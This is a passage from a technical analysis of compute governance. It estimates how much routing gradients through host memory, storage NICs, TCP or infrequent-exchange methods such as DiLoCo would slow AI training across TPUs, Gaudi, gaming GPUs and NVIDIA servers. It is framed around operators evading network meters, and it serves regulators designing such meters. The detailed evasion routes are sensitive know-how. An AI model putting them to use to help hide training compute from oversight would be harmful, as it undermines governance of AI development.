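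*How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives typical speeds of about 15 GB/s per chip for PCIe and about 25 GB/s per host for the data-centre network. The TPU v5p has four chips per host, so by these figures its PCIe links could deliver about 60 GB/s in total, and the network would run out of bandwidth well before PCIe did. Both are much slower than the v5p's chip-to-chip links, which each carry 100 GB/s in one direction.

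Google has now changed the design. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* explains that in earlier generations, data from the network went to host memory and was then copied to the TPU in a separate transfer. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) announced that the NICs for the TPU 8t, Google's newest training chip, read and write the TPU's memory without using the CPU or host memory, much as GPUDirect RDMA does on NVIDIA's hardware. Gupta and Mugazambi say this reduces latency and relieves bottlenecks in the host. The TPU 8t also gets up to four times the data-centre network bandwidth of its predecessor, which might well have been too much for a host that could handle the old network.

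The direct route still runs over PCIe, so a meter on the TPU's PCIe link would count gradients in both designs, while a meter in the host's memory system would count them only in the older design.

Ironwood, the generation before the TPU 8t, uses network cards (NICs) both for computation that spans several of its largest groups of chips and for loading data from storage (Makhija, 2025, *TPU Rack Overview*). As on Fire-Flyer 2, a count of all NIC traffic would mix gradients with training data.

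### Intel's Gaudi accelerators

Intel's Gaudi chips have built-in network ports, so they don't need a separate NIC. Each Gaudi 3 chip has 24 ports of 200 Gb/s, of which 21 connect it to the other seven chips in its server and three connect it to other servers.

Not every data centre connects those outside ports, so Gaudi's communication library has alternatives. According to Intel's *Scale-out via Host NIC*, the library looks for routes between servers in this order:

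1. the ports on the Gaudi chips themselves
2. the host's NICs, with direct access to Gaudi memory
3. the host's NICs, with the data passing through host memory

The library chooses the route automatically. It can fall back to sending traffic through host memory, even over ordinary TCP, because of how the servers are wired or which network cards they have. The people running the training job may not know which route their gradients take.

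Before February 2023, training across several of Amazon's DL1 servers, which use first-generation Gaudi chips, meant copying data through host memory. Intel's *Accelerate Distributed Training Performance Using Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) Peer Direct* compares that route with the direct one that replaced it. On 32 chips, an all-reduce of 32 MB ran at 12.1 GB/s through host memory and 21.1 GB/s directly. On 128 chips, a language model with 5 billion parameters trained at 391 samples per second through host memory and 675 directly. Intel describes the training speedup as about 1.5 times, but its throughput figures give 1.7.

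This model trained 42% slower through the host than over the direct route. That is a substantial loss, but Intel was advertising the direct route and chose a training setup with unusually heavy communication to demonstrate it. Other models would probably have slowed less on the same machines.

Host NICs can also carry traffic between chips in the same server. In the PCIe-card version of Gaudi 3, direct links join the eight cards into two groups of four. Intel suggests connecting the two groups through an external switch and host NICs that access the cards' memory directly. A NIC meter would then count traffic between cards in the same server, as it can on some NVIDIA machines.

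### Training on gaming GPUs

The host route is also the default on NVIDIA's recent gaming cards, which lack NVLink. NVIDIA's standard driver does not let them exchange data directly over PCIe either, so everything one GPU sends to another goes through host memory.

In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured communication on servers with eight RTX 5090s, first through host memory and then with direct transfers enabled on the same hardware.

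| Test | Through host memory | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Copy between two GPUs, one direction | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
| Copy between two GPUs, both directions at once | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s |
| Latency | 14.3 µs | 0.4 µs |
| All-reduce, four GPUs on one CPU | 16.33 GB/s | 46.31 GB/s |
| All-reduce, eight GPUs on two CPUs | 14.75 GB/s | 27.34 GB/s |
| All-reduce, 24 GPUs in three servers | 8.87 GB/s | 19.93 GB/s |

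The all-reduce figures are "bus bandwidth", which counts the bytes each GPU has to send. In a ring of eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 times the size of its gradient, so a bus bandwidth of 14.75 GB/s means the gradient is all-reduced at about 8.4 GB/s.

Latency is about 36 times worse through the host, but the all-reduce still runs at 35% to 54% of its direct speed. The host route is furthest behind among the four GPUs on one CPU, where the direct path works best. Adding the four GPUs on the other CPU cuts the direct speed by about 40% and the host-staged speed by only 10%. Luo and colleagues also warn that some cheaper CPUs handle direct traffic between many devices so badly that staging through host memory can be faster. That fits DeepSeek's experience with its AMD processors.

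They used the direct routes to train Puro-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on up to 96 GPUs. The run is therefore not an example of host-staged training, although they note that the same recipe works on the standard route with less bandwidth between servers.

Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model through the host. On a workstation with four RTX 4090s, their software processed 7,800 tokens per second, using 54% of the GPUs' theoretical computing speed. A single RTX 4090 processed 2,000 tokens per second on the same model, so four GPUs were about 3.9 times as fast as one, even though all communication between the GPUs went through host memory.

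Two techniques made this possible. The GPUs' copy engines move gradients while the processors work on the next layer, so most of the transfer time overlaps with computation. The software also keeps the model's weights in host memory. Each GPU sends its portion of the weights there once after an update, and the others can read it as often as they need. Since the data has to pass through host memory anyway, leaving a copy there adds no traffic.

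When Schultheis and Alistarh used NCCL instead, with the same GPUs and host route, training speed fell from 7,800 to 4,300 tokens per second. On four L40S cards, professional GPUs that can exchange data directly, the choice of library made little difference (9,900 against 9,500). Much of the slowdown with NCCL on the gaming cards therefore came from the software. An estimate of how much host routing slows training could be far too high if it is based only on NCCL's performance.

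The RTX 4090 is an easier test than the H100, however. It computes at about a sixth of the speed, which leaves more time to complete each transfer during computation. All four cards were also in one machine, so none of their traffic had to cross a network.

Demand for training on such hardware continues. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) evaluates another training system on eight RTX 4090s and uses it to fine-tune a model with 235 billion parameters using LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

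### Host routes and intent

An inspector who finds gradients in host memory can't conclude from the route alone that the operator is trying to evade a meter. DeepSeek used this route to save money, and Gaudi's software can use it automatically. It is the normal route on gaming GPUs and most TPUs.

How suspicious the route is depends partly on the hardware. On a B300 server that is working properly, NCCL would normally send gradients over NVLink and GPUDirect RDMA, so finding all of them in host memory would need explaining. If only a tenth were there, the operator might just have installed something like FlexLink.

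## How much bandwidth and latency does the host route cost?

On an eight-GPU server with 400 Gb/s NICs, sending gradients through host memory would cut the bandwidth between servers from about 400 GB/s to roughly 150 GB/s with RDMA, or 75 GB/s with ordinary TCP sockets. Both estimates depend heavily on the server's memory. Latency also rises, but gradients are so large that the lower bandwidth usually adds far more time than the extra latency does.

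### Five limits on bandwidth

A host-staged transfer uses the GPU's PCIe link, the CPU's PCIe ports, host memory, a NIC and, with sockets, many of the CPU's cores. Because the gradient travels in blocks, good software can keep all of this hardware busy at once, and the slowest part then sets the speed:

bandwidth = minimum of (GPU links, CPU ports, host memory ÷ k, CPU cores, NICs)

Each result is the whole server's speed in one direction when it sends and receives at the same rate. The divisor *k* is the number of memory reads and writes the server makes to send one byte and receive one byte. On the routes described earlier, *k* is 4 for RDMA and 8 for sockets.

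The formula only holds if the stages overlap. In *Exploring GPU-to-GPU Communication*, De Sensi, Pichetti and colleagues (2024) tested a simple version of the host route on three supercomputers, in which each copy had to finish before the next one began. Between GPUs in the same server, it was up to ten times slower than direct methods. Overlap also matters between servers. If each block has to cross a 64 GB/s PCIe link, a 50 GB/s network and another 64 GB/s PCIe link before the next block starts, the transfer averages about 20 GB/s, whereas overlapping blocks could reach 50 GB/s.

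Adding the gradients on the CPU can also be slow. On one of the three supercomputers, the communication library Open MPI copied each tensor into host memory and summed it there, and De Sensi and colleagues found its all-reduce extremely slow. In *Orrery* (2026), a simulator of such transfers, both the copying and the summing take longer as the tensor grows. DeepSeek's HFReduce shows that better software can do the same copying and summing well.

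### The limits on one server

The example server has eight GPUs with PCIe Gen5 links, each paired with a 400 Gb/s NIC, and two 400 Gb/s storage cards. Each NIC can carry 50 GB/s each way, so the direct route should carry 8 × 50 = 400 GB/s each way. Ma and colleagues measured 49 GB/s per NIC on a DGX B200, which also has eight 400 Gb/s NICs. NCCL's ring all-reduce processed gradients there at 191 GB/s, close to half of 400 GB/s, because a ring all-reduce sends nearly twice the gradients' size in data.

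The GPUs' own PCIe links are not the bottleneck. Each can carry 64 GB/s in each direction in theory, and Luo and colleagues measured 56 GB/s on gaming cards with the same type of link. Eight links can therefore carry 512 GB/s in theory, or about 450 GB/s at the measured rate.

The CPU's ports can be a tighter limit, because several devices often share one. *Memory Offloading for Large Language Model Inference with Latency SLO Guarantees* (2025) notes that when GPUs share a PCIe connection to the host, each may get only a fraction of its bandwidth. Suppose each GPU in the example shares a link to the CPU with its paired NIC. Direct traffic bypasses that link, but a staged block crosses it twice in each server, once in each direction. Each GPU can then send and receive only 32 GB/s, which limits the server to 256 GB/s each way. Sending through a NIC attached elsewhere would avoid crossing the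 same link twice.

Data may also have to cross from one CPU to the other. *Towards a Manageable Intra-Host Network* (Kong, Lou and colleagues, 2023) gives 20 to 72 GB/s for that connection on PCIe Gen4-era servers. An operator can put each GPU's buffer in the memory of the nearest CPU, but half the GPUs may still be attached to a different CPU than a given storage card.

Host memory bandwidth is usually the tightest limit. Assuming 600 GB/s of usable memory bandwidth, staging with RDMA could run at 600 / 4 = 150 GB/s each way. Sockets add a copy at each end, which lowers this to 600 / 8 = 75 GB/s.

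Sockets also need many CPU cores. Du and Nikolaev (2025), in *Joyride*, measured Linux's TCP software on recent AMD server processors. A single process reached at most about 25 Gb/s, and filling a 100 Gb/s card took four to eight cores, or 1.6 to 3.1 GB/s per core. At that rate, sending 75 GB/s would occupy 24 to 48 cores, and receiving 75 GB/s would occupy about as many again if it takes the same CPU time per byte. The true number might be higher, because cores interfere with each other more as more of them share the work.

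Much of that effort goes into copying. *FlexiNS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one core can copy only about 7 GB/s, so the copying for a 400 Gb/s card takes more than 15 cores, not counting the work of running the protocol. In Du and Nikolaev's test, software that bypasses the operating system nearly filled the 100 Gb/s card with one core, although it handled raw packets without TCP. An operator whose cards support RDMA would have little reason to use sockets.

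The last limit is the speed of the NICs. The table gives all five limits in GB/s each way, assuming the operator can spare 64 cores and splits them evenly between sending and receiving.

| Limit | Host memory, then RDMA | Host memory, then TCP |
|---|---|---|
| GPU links | 512 | 512 |
| CPU ports, if each GPU shares one with its NIC | 256 | 256 |
| Host memory | 150 | 75 |
| CPU cores | little effect | 50–100 |
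| NICs: the eight paired with GPUs | 400 | 400 |
| NICs: the two storage cards only | 100 | 100 |

The last row matters most if an inspector meters only the paired NICs. The operator could then send at most 100 GB/s with RDMA over the unmetered cards, a quarter of the direct speed, and those cards would also have to carry their ordinary storage traffic. DeepSeek-V3's servers had one 400 Gb/s storage card each, which would allow 50 GB/s, an eighth of the direct speed. The management port, at about 0.1 GB/s, adds almost nothing.

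On a B300 server, the paired NICs are twice as fast, so the direct route carries 800 GB/s. Staging would still run at 150 GB/s if the memory were the same, less than a fifth of the direct speed. Faster networks make the host route relatively slower unless host memory improves too, but faster storage cards, like NVIDIA's newest, help the operator.

### How firm is the memory estimate?

The 600 GB/s is an assumption, and servers vary widely. A server with two CPUs and twelve channels of DDR5-6400 memory per CPU has a rated bandwidth of about 1,230 GB/s, and we assume that real traffic gets about half of that. Chen and colleagues measured about 160 GB/s on a server with eight DDR5 channels, which is roughly half the rating if the memory was DDR5-4800. A server with twice that measured bandwidth would have 320 GB/s, which would allow only 80 GB/s each way with RDMA and 40 GB/s with sockets.

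Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek describe a similar problem. They estimate that devices using 160 lanes of PCIe 5.0 at full speed would move more than 640 GB/s and need about 1 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which they call a significant challenge for conventional memory. The extra memory bandwidth presumably allows for the gap between rated and usable bandwidth. Staging at 150 GB/s each way puts nearly as much traffic on PCIe, 600 GB/s per server, because it takes four 150 GB/s transfers between the server's devices and its memory.

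CPU caches can make staging faster than these estimates. The counts of four and eight apply when every byte goes to the memory chips and back. Kong and colleagues describe an Intel feature, Data Direct I/O, that lets devices write directly into the CPU's cache. If the next device reads a block while it is still in the cache, it need not come from the memory chips. However, only part of the cache accepts these writes, and at high speed new blocks can push out older ones before they are read. Each of NCCL's buffers takes up to 4 MiB, and a server with eight GPUs needs many of them.

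Measurements suggest that caches do reduce memory traffic on the socket route. Chen and colleagues found that Linux's network software used about 1.9 times as much memory bandwidth as RDMA for the same traffic. Their data started and ended in host memory, where RDMA needs one read and one write, so sockets needed about 3.8 operations, compared with six without caches. Adding one write and one read for the GPU gives 5.8 operations instead of eight, and 600 GB/s of memory bandwidth would then support about 100 GB/s each way. This is only a rough correction, because the test used 2 KB packets and no GPUs.

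With RDMA, perfect caching would remove the memory limit and leave the CPU's ports as the bottleneck, at 256 GB/s in the example. A meter's designer should therefore treat 150 GB/s as a reasonable estimate of what an operator could achieve, not a ceiling. Real systems can also fall short of such estimates. HFReduce reached about two thirds of the speed DeepSeek had calculated.

### Traffic that would otherwise use NVLink

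These figures are for traffic between servers. Host memory is a far worse substitute for NVLink inside a server. A block passing between two GPUs in the same server needs one write and one read, so 600 GB/s of memory bandwidth supports 300 GB/s of traffic among all eight GPUs. NVLink in a B300 server gives them 7,200 GB/s, 24 times as much. Moving traffic off NVLink would also use memory bandwidth that traffic between servers needs.

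An operator evading a network meter would therefore want to keep using NVLink inside each server. The GPUs could then combine their gradients first, as the bridged pairs in DeepSeek's cluster did, and send only the result through the host.

### Latency and message size

The time for an all-reduce is roughly

time = steps × delay per step + bytes ÷ bandwidth

Each step waits for the previous one, and a ring of eight GPUs takes 14 steps however small the tensor is. The next table applies the formula to Luo and colleagues' figures for eight RTX 5090s. Latency is 0.4 µs and bandwidth is 27.34 GB/s directly, compared with 14.3 µs and 14.75 GB/s through host memory.

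| Size of tensor | Direct | Through host memory | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 KiB | 6 µs | 201 µs | 33 times |
| 1 MB | 70 µs | 319 µs | 4.6 times |
| 50 MB | 3.2 ms | 6.1 ms | 1.9 times |
| 1 GB | 64 ms | 119 ms | 1.9 times |

Small tensors slow down the most because latency makes up almost all of their transfer time. The 33-fold slowdown is probably an overestimate, since communication libraries add fixed overhead on either route. For example, Ma and colleagues measured 24 µs for a direct 64 KiB ring all-reduce inside a B200 server. Small tensors still slow down more than large ones, and by 50 MB the latency hardly matters.

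Inference sends many of these small tensors. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*, Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues (2026) split the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B across two machines by tensor parallelism. Generating each token for a single user takes 64 all-reduces of 8 KiB, one after another. Training can send gradients in a few very large operations, and even its tensor parallelism uses large tensors, about 50 MB each in Avesani and colleagues' example. The host route's added latency therefore hinders inference more than training.

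Staging latency can still slow a large cluster that uses one long ring. If staging added 100 µs to every step, a ring of 16 servers would take 3 ms longer over its 30 steps, which is small compared with the 125 ms needed to all-reduce a 10 GB gradient at 150 GB/s. A ring of 1,000 servers has 1,998 steps and would take 200 ms longer, which is more than the transfer time. Tree-shaped algorithms like HFReduce's avoid this problem because their number of steps grows much more slowly with cluster size.

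### Latency between servers

Between servers, both routes cross the network, so the host adds a smaller share of the total delay. *fabric-lib* (2025) measured RDMA transfers on 400 Gb/s NICs. Single messages moved at 44 Gb/s for 64 KiB, 245 Gb/s for 1 MiB, and 378 Gb/s for 32 MiB. A fixed delay of about 11 µs per message, plus the transfer time at full speed, fits these results fairly closely. When the software issued many 8 KiB messages together, the NIC reached 320 Gb/s, so small messages are slow mainly when each has to wait for the previous one.

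Having the CPU direct the transfer adds very little latency. On H100s, *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025) measured a round trip of 16.7 µs for small messages when the GPU instructed the NIC and 18.0 µs when a CPU thread did. The data stayed out of host memory in both cases, so the 1.3 µs difference comes only from using the CPU to instruct the NIC.

Moving traffic to a storage card on a different type of network need not add much latency either. DeepSeek's storage cards used RoCE, which runs RDMA over Ethernet, while its paired NICs used InfiniBand. For 64-byte messages, Zhao and colleagues measured latencies of 3.6 to 5.6 µs on RoCE and 2.8 to 3.7 µs on InfiniBand.

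TCP is much slower than RDMA for small messages. In Bhimani and colleagues' tests, an 8 KiB all-reduce between two machines took 27 µs with RDMA and 143 µs with TCP. From 8 KiB to 1 MiB, RDMA delivered 2.4 to 9 times the bandwidth of TCP. The set-up may explain part of the gap, because the TCP tests used one cable instead of two and a different second machine. The machines have no GPUDirect RDMA, so all their network traffic passes through host buffers. Their CPU and GPU share a single memory, so this staging adds copies but no transfer across PCIe.

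Staging is sometimes faster than direct transfer. On AMD's MI300A, which combines a CPU and GPU in one package, *Inter-APU Communication on AMD MI300A Systems via Infinity Fabric* (2025) reports that very small messages within one server took 1.9 µs when staged by the CPU and 4.8 µs when sent directly. Staging also gave higher bandwidth for messages of up to about 1 MB. De Sensi and colleagues saw a similar advantage on an older AMD machine. They explain that its CPU can read and write GPU memory with ordinary instructions, which NVIDIA's GPUs do not permit.

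Much of the delay in staging seems to come from software. Kong and colleagues put the delay at 30 to 120 nanoseconds for a PCIe link and 130 to 220 nanoseconds for the connection between CPUs. A few such links add up to well under a microsecond, but Luo and colleagues measured 14.3 µs. A skilled operator might therefore reduce the delay considerably without changing the hardware.

### Competition from other work in the host

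Other programs on the server also use host memory bandwidth. When that bandwidth is the limit, every 100 GB/s they use slows a transfer staged with RDMA by 25 GB/s in each direction. Delays grow before the bandwidth is fully used. *Pushing the Memory Bandwidth Wall with CXL-enabled Idle I/O Bandwidth Harvesting* (2025) reports considerable queueing once programs use more than about half of the available bandwidth.

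Memory can also limit network throughput when CPU use is low. *Design and Empirical Evaluation of a Network-Centric, On-Premises Architecture for Earth Observation* (2026) describes servers whose CPU use dropped to 39% under heavy contention, while their network traffic fell to about 176 Gb/s, because the cores were waiting for memory. An inspector therefore cannot infer from idle CPUs that the host could carry more traffic.

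Sockets are especially vulnerable to competition for memory because the CPU has to copy every byte. When Chen and colleagues ran a memory-intensive program beside a server using Linux's network software, the delay for the slowest 1% of messages rose about tenfold. RDMA traffic should hold up better under moderate load. *Congesting Distributed AI Within the Host Network* (Eriksson Kling and Gunnarsson, 2026) summarises earlier experiments by Vuppalapati and colleagues, in which programs on the CPU slowed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 while devices using the same memory lost little or no speed. Once the CPU programs wrote enough to saturate the memory, the devices slowed down too.

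Eriksson Kling and Gunnarsson then ran deliberately disruptive programs beside AI workloads on two university clusters. A transformer that fetched its data from host memory at every step slowed most when a disruptive program flooded that memory. The same program had no effect on another transformer that kept its data in GPU memory and exchanged results directly between GPUs, though flooding the connection between the two CPUs did slow it. A graph neural network that read its data from host memory took up to 3.3 times as long to train.

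These attacks are much harsher than ordinary background work, and a developer training a large model normally has the servers to itself, but its own software can still compete for the PCIe link. Zhao and colleagues report that during inference, moving stored data from CPU memory to a GPU can fill the link and delay the GPU's network traffic. In training, a system that keeps optimizer state in host memory would generate transfers that compete with staged gradients in the same way.

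### The estimate for a superchip

On NVIDIA's superchips, the link between GPU and CPU is no longer a serious limit, and the bottleneck is now on the other side of the CPU. In the Grace Blackwell generation, one CPU serves two GPUs, each of which can send it roughly 200 GB/s.

Each of the two GPUs in a GB300 has an 800 Gb/s NIC, so the direct route carries 200 GB/s each way for the pair. The Grace CPU's PCIe Gen5 links to the NICs are half as fast, so the pair could exchange only 100 GB/s each way by staging. With *k* = 4, staging at that rate would use 400 GB/s of the CPU's memory bandwidth. If the memory sustained only 300 GB/s, the staged rate would fall to 75 GB/s each way.

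| Machine | Direct, per GPU | Staged with RDMA, per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU server with 400 Gb/s NICs | 50 GB/s | 19 GB/s |
| Eight-GPU server with 800 Gb/s NICs | 100 GB/s | 19 GB/s |
| GB300 superchip | 100 GB/s | 50 GB/s |

The first two rows assume 600 GB/s of usable memory bandwidth per server, and the third assumes 400 GB/s per CPU. On those assumptions, the host route cuts bandwidth by a factor of two on the GB300 and by a factor of more than five on an eight-GPU server with equally fast NICs. A penalty measured on one kind of machine can therefore be a very poor estimate for another.

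Vera Rubin doubles the speed of the link between GPU and CPU, but it also doubles the network bandwidth per GPU. Staging traffic in host memory at the full network speed would take about 1,600 GB/s of memory bandwidth for each CPU, well above the 1 TB/s that Zhao and colleagues considered difficult for a whole server. If the operator can use only a storage card, that card's speed limits the traffic, however fast the link to the CPU is.

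## How much would a whole training run slow down?

Losing bandwidth slows training only if the GPUs have to wait for data. Gradients can travel while the GPUs are still computing, so cutting the bandwidth between servers from 400 to 150 GB/s may add almost no time to a run. In the example below, sending gradients through the host could leave the length of each training step unchanged or as much as triple it, depending mostly on which network cards carry them.

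### When communication adds time

The backward pass works from the model's last layer to its first. Each layer's gradient is ready as soon as the pass has dealt with that layer, so training software sends gradients in groups, called buckets, while the GPUs compute the rest. Only transfers that are still running when the backward pass ends delay the next step. *Leto* (2026), which describes a system for recovering from hardware failures, calculates this delay, the "exposed" time, as

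exposed time = max(0, *f* − *W*)

*W* is the length of the backward pass, and *f* is the time from the start of that pass until the last bucket arrives. Buckets travel one at a time, so each starts once its gradients are ready and the previous bucket has arrived. With many small buckets, the exposed time is close to the total transfer time minus *W*, or close to zero if the transfers take less than *W*. A simulator built on this formula predicted the step times of five models with an average error of about 2%.

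Overlapping communication with computation can still slow the computation. *Chopper* (2025), a study of GPU efficiency in training, found that matrix multiplications tend to take longer when communication runs alongside them. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each H800 for communication during training. Host staging can avoid part of this slowdown by using the GPU's copy engines, as HFReduce does.

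### A 70-billion-parameter example

The example model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. It has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. It trains on 128 servers with eight GPUs each. Every server holds one copy of the model, split among its GPUs by tensor parallelism over NVLink, and the servers use data parallelism with one another. This layout is realistic, since *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with the same width and number of layers on groups of eight B200s.

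Each step processes 4.2 million tokens, or about 32,800 per server, and each GPU sustains 400 TFLOP/s (400 trillion operations per second). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so a step takes

6 × 70 billion × 4.2 million ÷ (1,024 × 400 trillion) ≈ 4.3 seconds.

The backward pass takes 2.9 seconds of that. The gradient is 140 GB at two bytes per value. In a ring of 128 servers, each server sends and receives about 278 GB per step. The next table uses the bandwidths estimated earlier for a server with 400 Gb/s NICs.

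| Route between servers | Bandwidth each way | Transfer time | Step with full overlap | Step with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 400 GB/s | 0.7 s | 4.3 s | 5.0 s |
| Host memory, RDMA | 150 GB/s | 1.9 s | 4.3 s | 6.2 s |
| Host memory, two 400 Gb/s storage cards | 100 GB/s | 2.8 s | 4.3 s | 7.1 s |
| Host memory, TCP | 75 GB/s | 3.7 s | 5.1 s | 8.0 s |
| Host memory, one 400 Gb/s storage card | 50 GB/s | 5.6 s | 7.0 s | 9.9 s |
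| Host memory, one 200 Gb/s card | 25 GB/s | 11.1 s | 12.5 s | 15.4 s |

With full overlap, staging with RDMA barely lengthens the training step. The last bucket adds about 0.03 seconds because its gradients are ready only when the backward pass ends. TCP makes the step 19% longer, and a single 200 Gb/s card per server, as in DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer 2, makes it nearly three times as long.

Full overlap is an optimistic assumption. If a server's GPUs can't hold the intermediate results for 32,800 tokens at once, they process the tokens in several micro-batches and add up the gradients. The totals are then ready only during the last micro-batch. With four micro-batches, the time available for overlap falls from 2.9 to 0.7 seconds. Transfers by the direct route still just fit in that time, but staging with RDMA runs 1.1 seconds over, which makes the step 26% longer.

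Slower host memory would also lengthen each step. At 320 GB/s, the lower bandwidth considered earlier, a fully overlapped step would take 4.9 seconds with RDMA and 8.4 seconds with TCP.

### How much bandwidth is enough?

The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. The backward pass needs four operations per parameter for each token, and the ring sends almost four bytes per parameter for each step. The gradients therefore arrive in time, given full overlap, if

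bandwidth per server (bytes/s) ≥ computing speed per server (operations/s) ÷ tokens per model copy

In the example, that is 3.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 32,800, or about 98 GB/s. Faster GPUs need more bandwidth. At a sustained 1,000 TFLOP/s per GPU, the requirement would be 244 GB/s, and staging at 150 GB/s would make each step about 40% longer. A penalty measured on old GPUs may therefore be too low for new ones.

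The same rule works when a copy of the model spans several servers. In Scher and Thiergart's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, each copy occupied 16 servers and processed about 131,000 tokens per step, so about 24 GB/s per server would have been enough. Even with no overlap, staging that run's gradients at 150 GB/s would have taken 0.7 seconds, compared with a 6.2-second step. Large training runs on good networks have bandwidth to spare for this traffic. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) assumes that gradient exchange isn't overlapped with anything, yet still omits it from its step-time estimate as negligible.

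### If tensor parallelism loses NVLink

In all the figures so far, tensor-parallel traffic stays on NVLink. Tensor parallelism in the example needs four all-reduces in each of the 80 layers, and each one sums 537 MB of data across the server's eight GPUs. Every GPU therefore sends about 300 GB per step and receives the same amount.

An H100's NVLink, at 450 GB/s in each direction, moves this in about 0.7 seconds. Host memory could give each GPU about 37.5 GB/s, so the same traffic would take 8 seconds. The GPUs would spend most of that time waiting, because a layer usually can't continue until it has the sum. *Automatically Planning Optimal Parallel Strategy for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that, in the backward pass, the GPUs can compute the gradients of the weights while they exchange the gradients of the activations. But the weight gradients take only about 1.4 seconds to compute,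 so the step would still take about 10 to 12 seconds, roughly two and a half times the original. It could take even longer, because this traffic would leave little host memory bandwidth for exchanges between servers.

An operator could change the training method instead. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's NVLink is slow, and relied on pipeline and expert parallelism.

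### Pipeline parallelism moves less data

Suppose the operator arranges the 128 servers into 16 groups of eight. Each group holds one copy of the model, with ten layers per server, and processes about 262,000 tokens per step. 4.3 GB of activations go forward and 4.3 GB of gradients come back across each boundary between servers. Each server holds an eighth of the model, so its share of the all-reduce falls from 278 GB to 33 GB.

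A pipeline leaves servers idle for part of each training step. The last server waits for the first micro-batch to reach it, and the first server waits for the last micro-batch to come back. For a simple pipeline with *S* stages and *M* micro-batches, *Leto*'s formula gives a total of *M* + *S* − 1 periods, and each server works for only *M* of them. With eight stages and eight micro-batches, each server works for eight of 15 periods, so the GPUs are idle 47% of the time and the step takes 8.1 seconds.

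With 64 micro-batches, the idle share falls to 10% and the computation takes 4.8 seconds, if the GPUs remain as efficient on the smaller pieces. The all-reduce over a single 200 Gb/s card would then add at most 1.3 seconds, for a step of about 6.1 seconds, compared with 12.5 seconds for the same card under data parallelism between servers. A regulator who assumes that the operator will keep the original layout could therefore considerably overestimate the slowdown.

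### Expert parallelism is harder to hide

In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert is a small sub-network that processes only some of the tokens. Expert parallelism places these experts on different GPUs, so in nearly every layer the GPUs have to send tokens to their experts and return the results.

DeepSeek designed its V3 model to limit this traffic. The model sends each token to eight of 256 experts, on at most four servers. The token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink distributes it within the server. Zhao and colleagues report about 7,000 values per token, with one byte for each value on the way to the experts and two on the way back. For four servers, those figures imply up to 84 KB per token per layer. Over 61 layers, that is around 10 MB per token, assuming the backward pass needs as much again.

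At 400 TFLOP/s, a GPU needs about 0.6 milliseconds to do a token's share of the computation. Moving 10 MB takes 0.2 milliseconds directly over the GPU's own NIC and 0.55 milliseconds through host memory with RDMA. The host route could therefore keep up with the computation only if nearly all the communication overlapped with it. If eight GPUs shared one 400 Gb/s storage card, the transfer would take 1.6 milliseconds and training would slow down by a factor of at least 2.6.

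Slowdown estimates for mixture-of-experts models are less reliable than those for dense models. DeepSeek overlaps one micro-batch's communication with another's computation, and the time saved depends on how well the schedule lines them up. *TerraceMoE* (2026) tried to predict step times from measurements of expert traffic but abandoned the attempt, because the sum of the separate timings differed from the real change in step time by a factor of about five. *Leto* notes that when experts are spread over several servers, their traffic competes with gradient traffic for the same network.

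### Larger batches

The gradient is the same size however many tokens are in the batch, so a larger batch gives the GPUs more work without adding traffic. If the dense example used 16.8 million tokens per step, about as many as Llama 3.1 405B did, the backward pass would take 11.5 seconds, just long enough for a single 200 Gb/s card to deliver the gradients. But if the servers needed four micro-batches for this batch, only the last would overlap with the transfer, and the step would take about 1.5 times as long as on the direct route.

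An operator can't enlarge the batch indefinitely, because beyond some size the model learns less from each token. Expert-parallel and tensor-parallel traffic also grows with the number of tokens, so a larger batch doesn't reduce that traffic per token.

### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduces the traffic much further. Each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for *H* steps without contacting the others. The groups then average their parameter changes, apply the result and continue from the same parameters. This cuts the traffic between groups by a factor of *H*.

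It takes only a few local steps to hide a slow host route. *LACCO* (2026) calculates the minimum by adding the time for the exchange to the time for the update that follows, dividing by the time for one step, and rounding up. It counts transfers between CPU and GPU as part of the update. In the dense example, the exchange takes 11.1 seconds over a single 200 Gb/s card and a step takes 4.3 seconds, so three local steps are enough if the update is quick. With four bytes per value, as *LACCO* assumes, the minimum is six steps.

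Existing methods use far more than that. In Lidin and colleagues' run, each group trained for 30 steps between exchanges. It sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, at two bits each, and carried what it had left out into later rounds. This made each update more than 146 times smaller. The groups communicated over ordinary internet connections, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the GPUs spent 94.5% of the time computing. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but it did worse on some other tests. It was trained on about half as many tokens as Meta's model and on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence of exactly how much the method reduces a model's performance.

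*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test. Google's system divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at every step, so each fragment is exchanged once every 24 steps and the traffic stays steady. Every group copies its model into host memory after each step, and a program running on CPUs collects the fragments over the data-centre network. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 with ordinary data parallelism, and the two were also nearly equal on image tests. The method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. It matched data parallelism for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and for two mixture-of-experts models.

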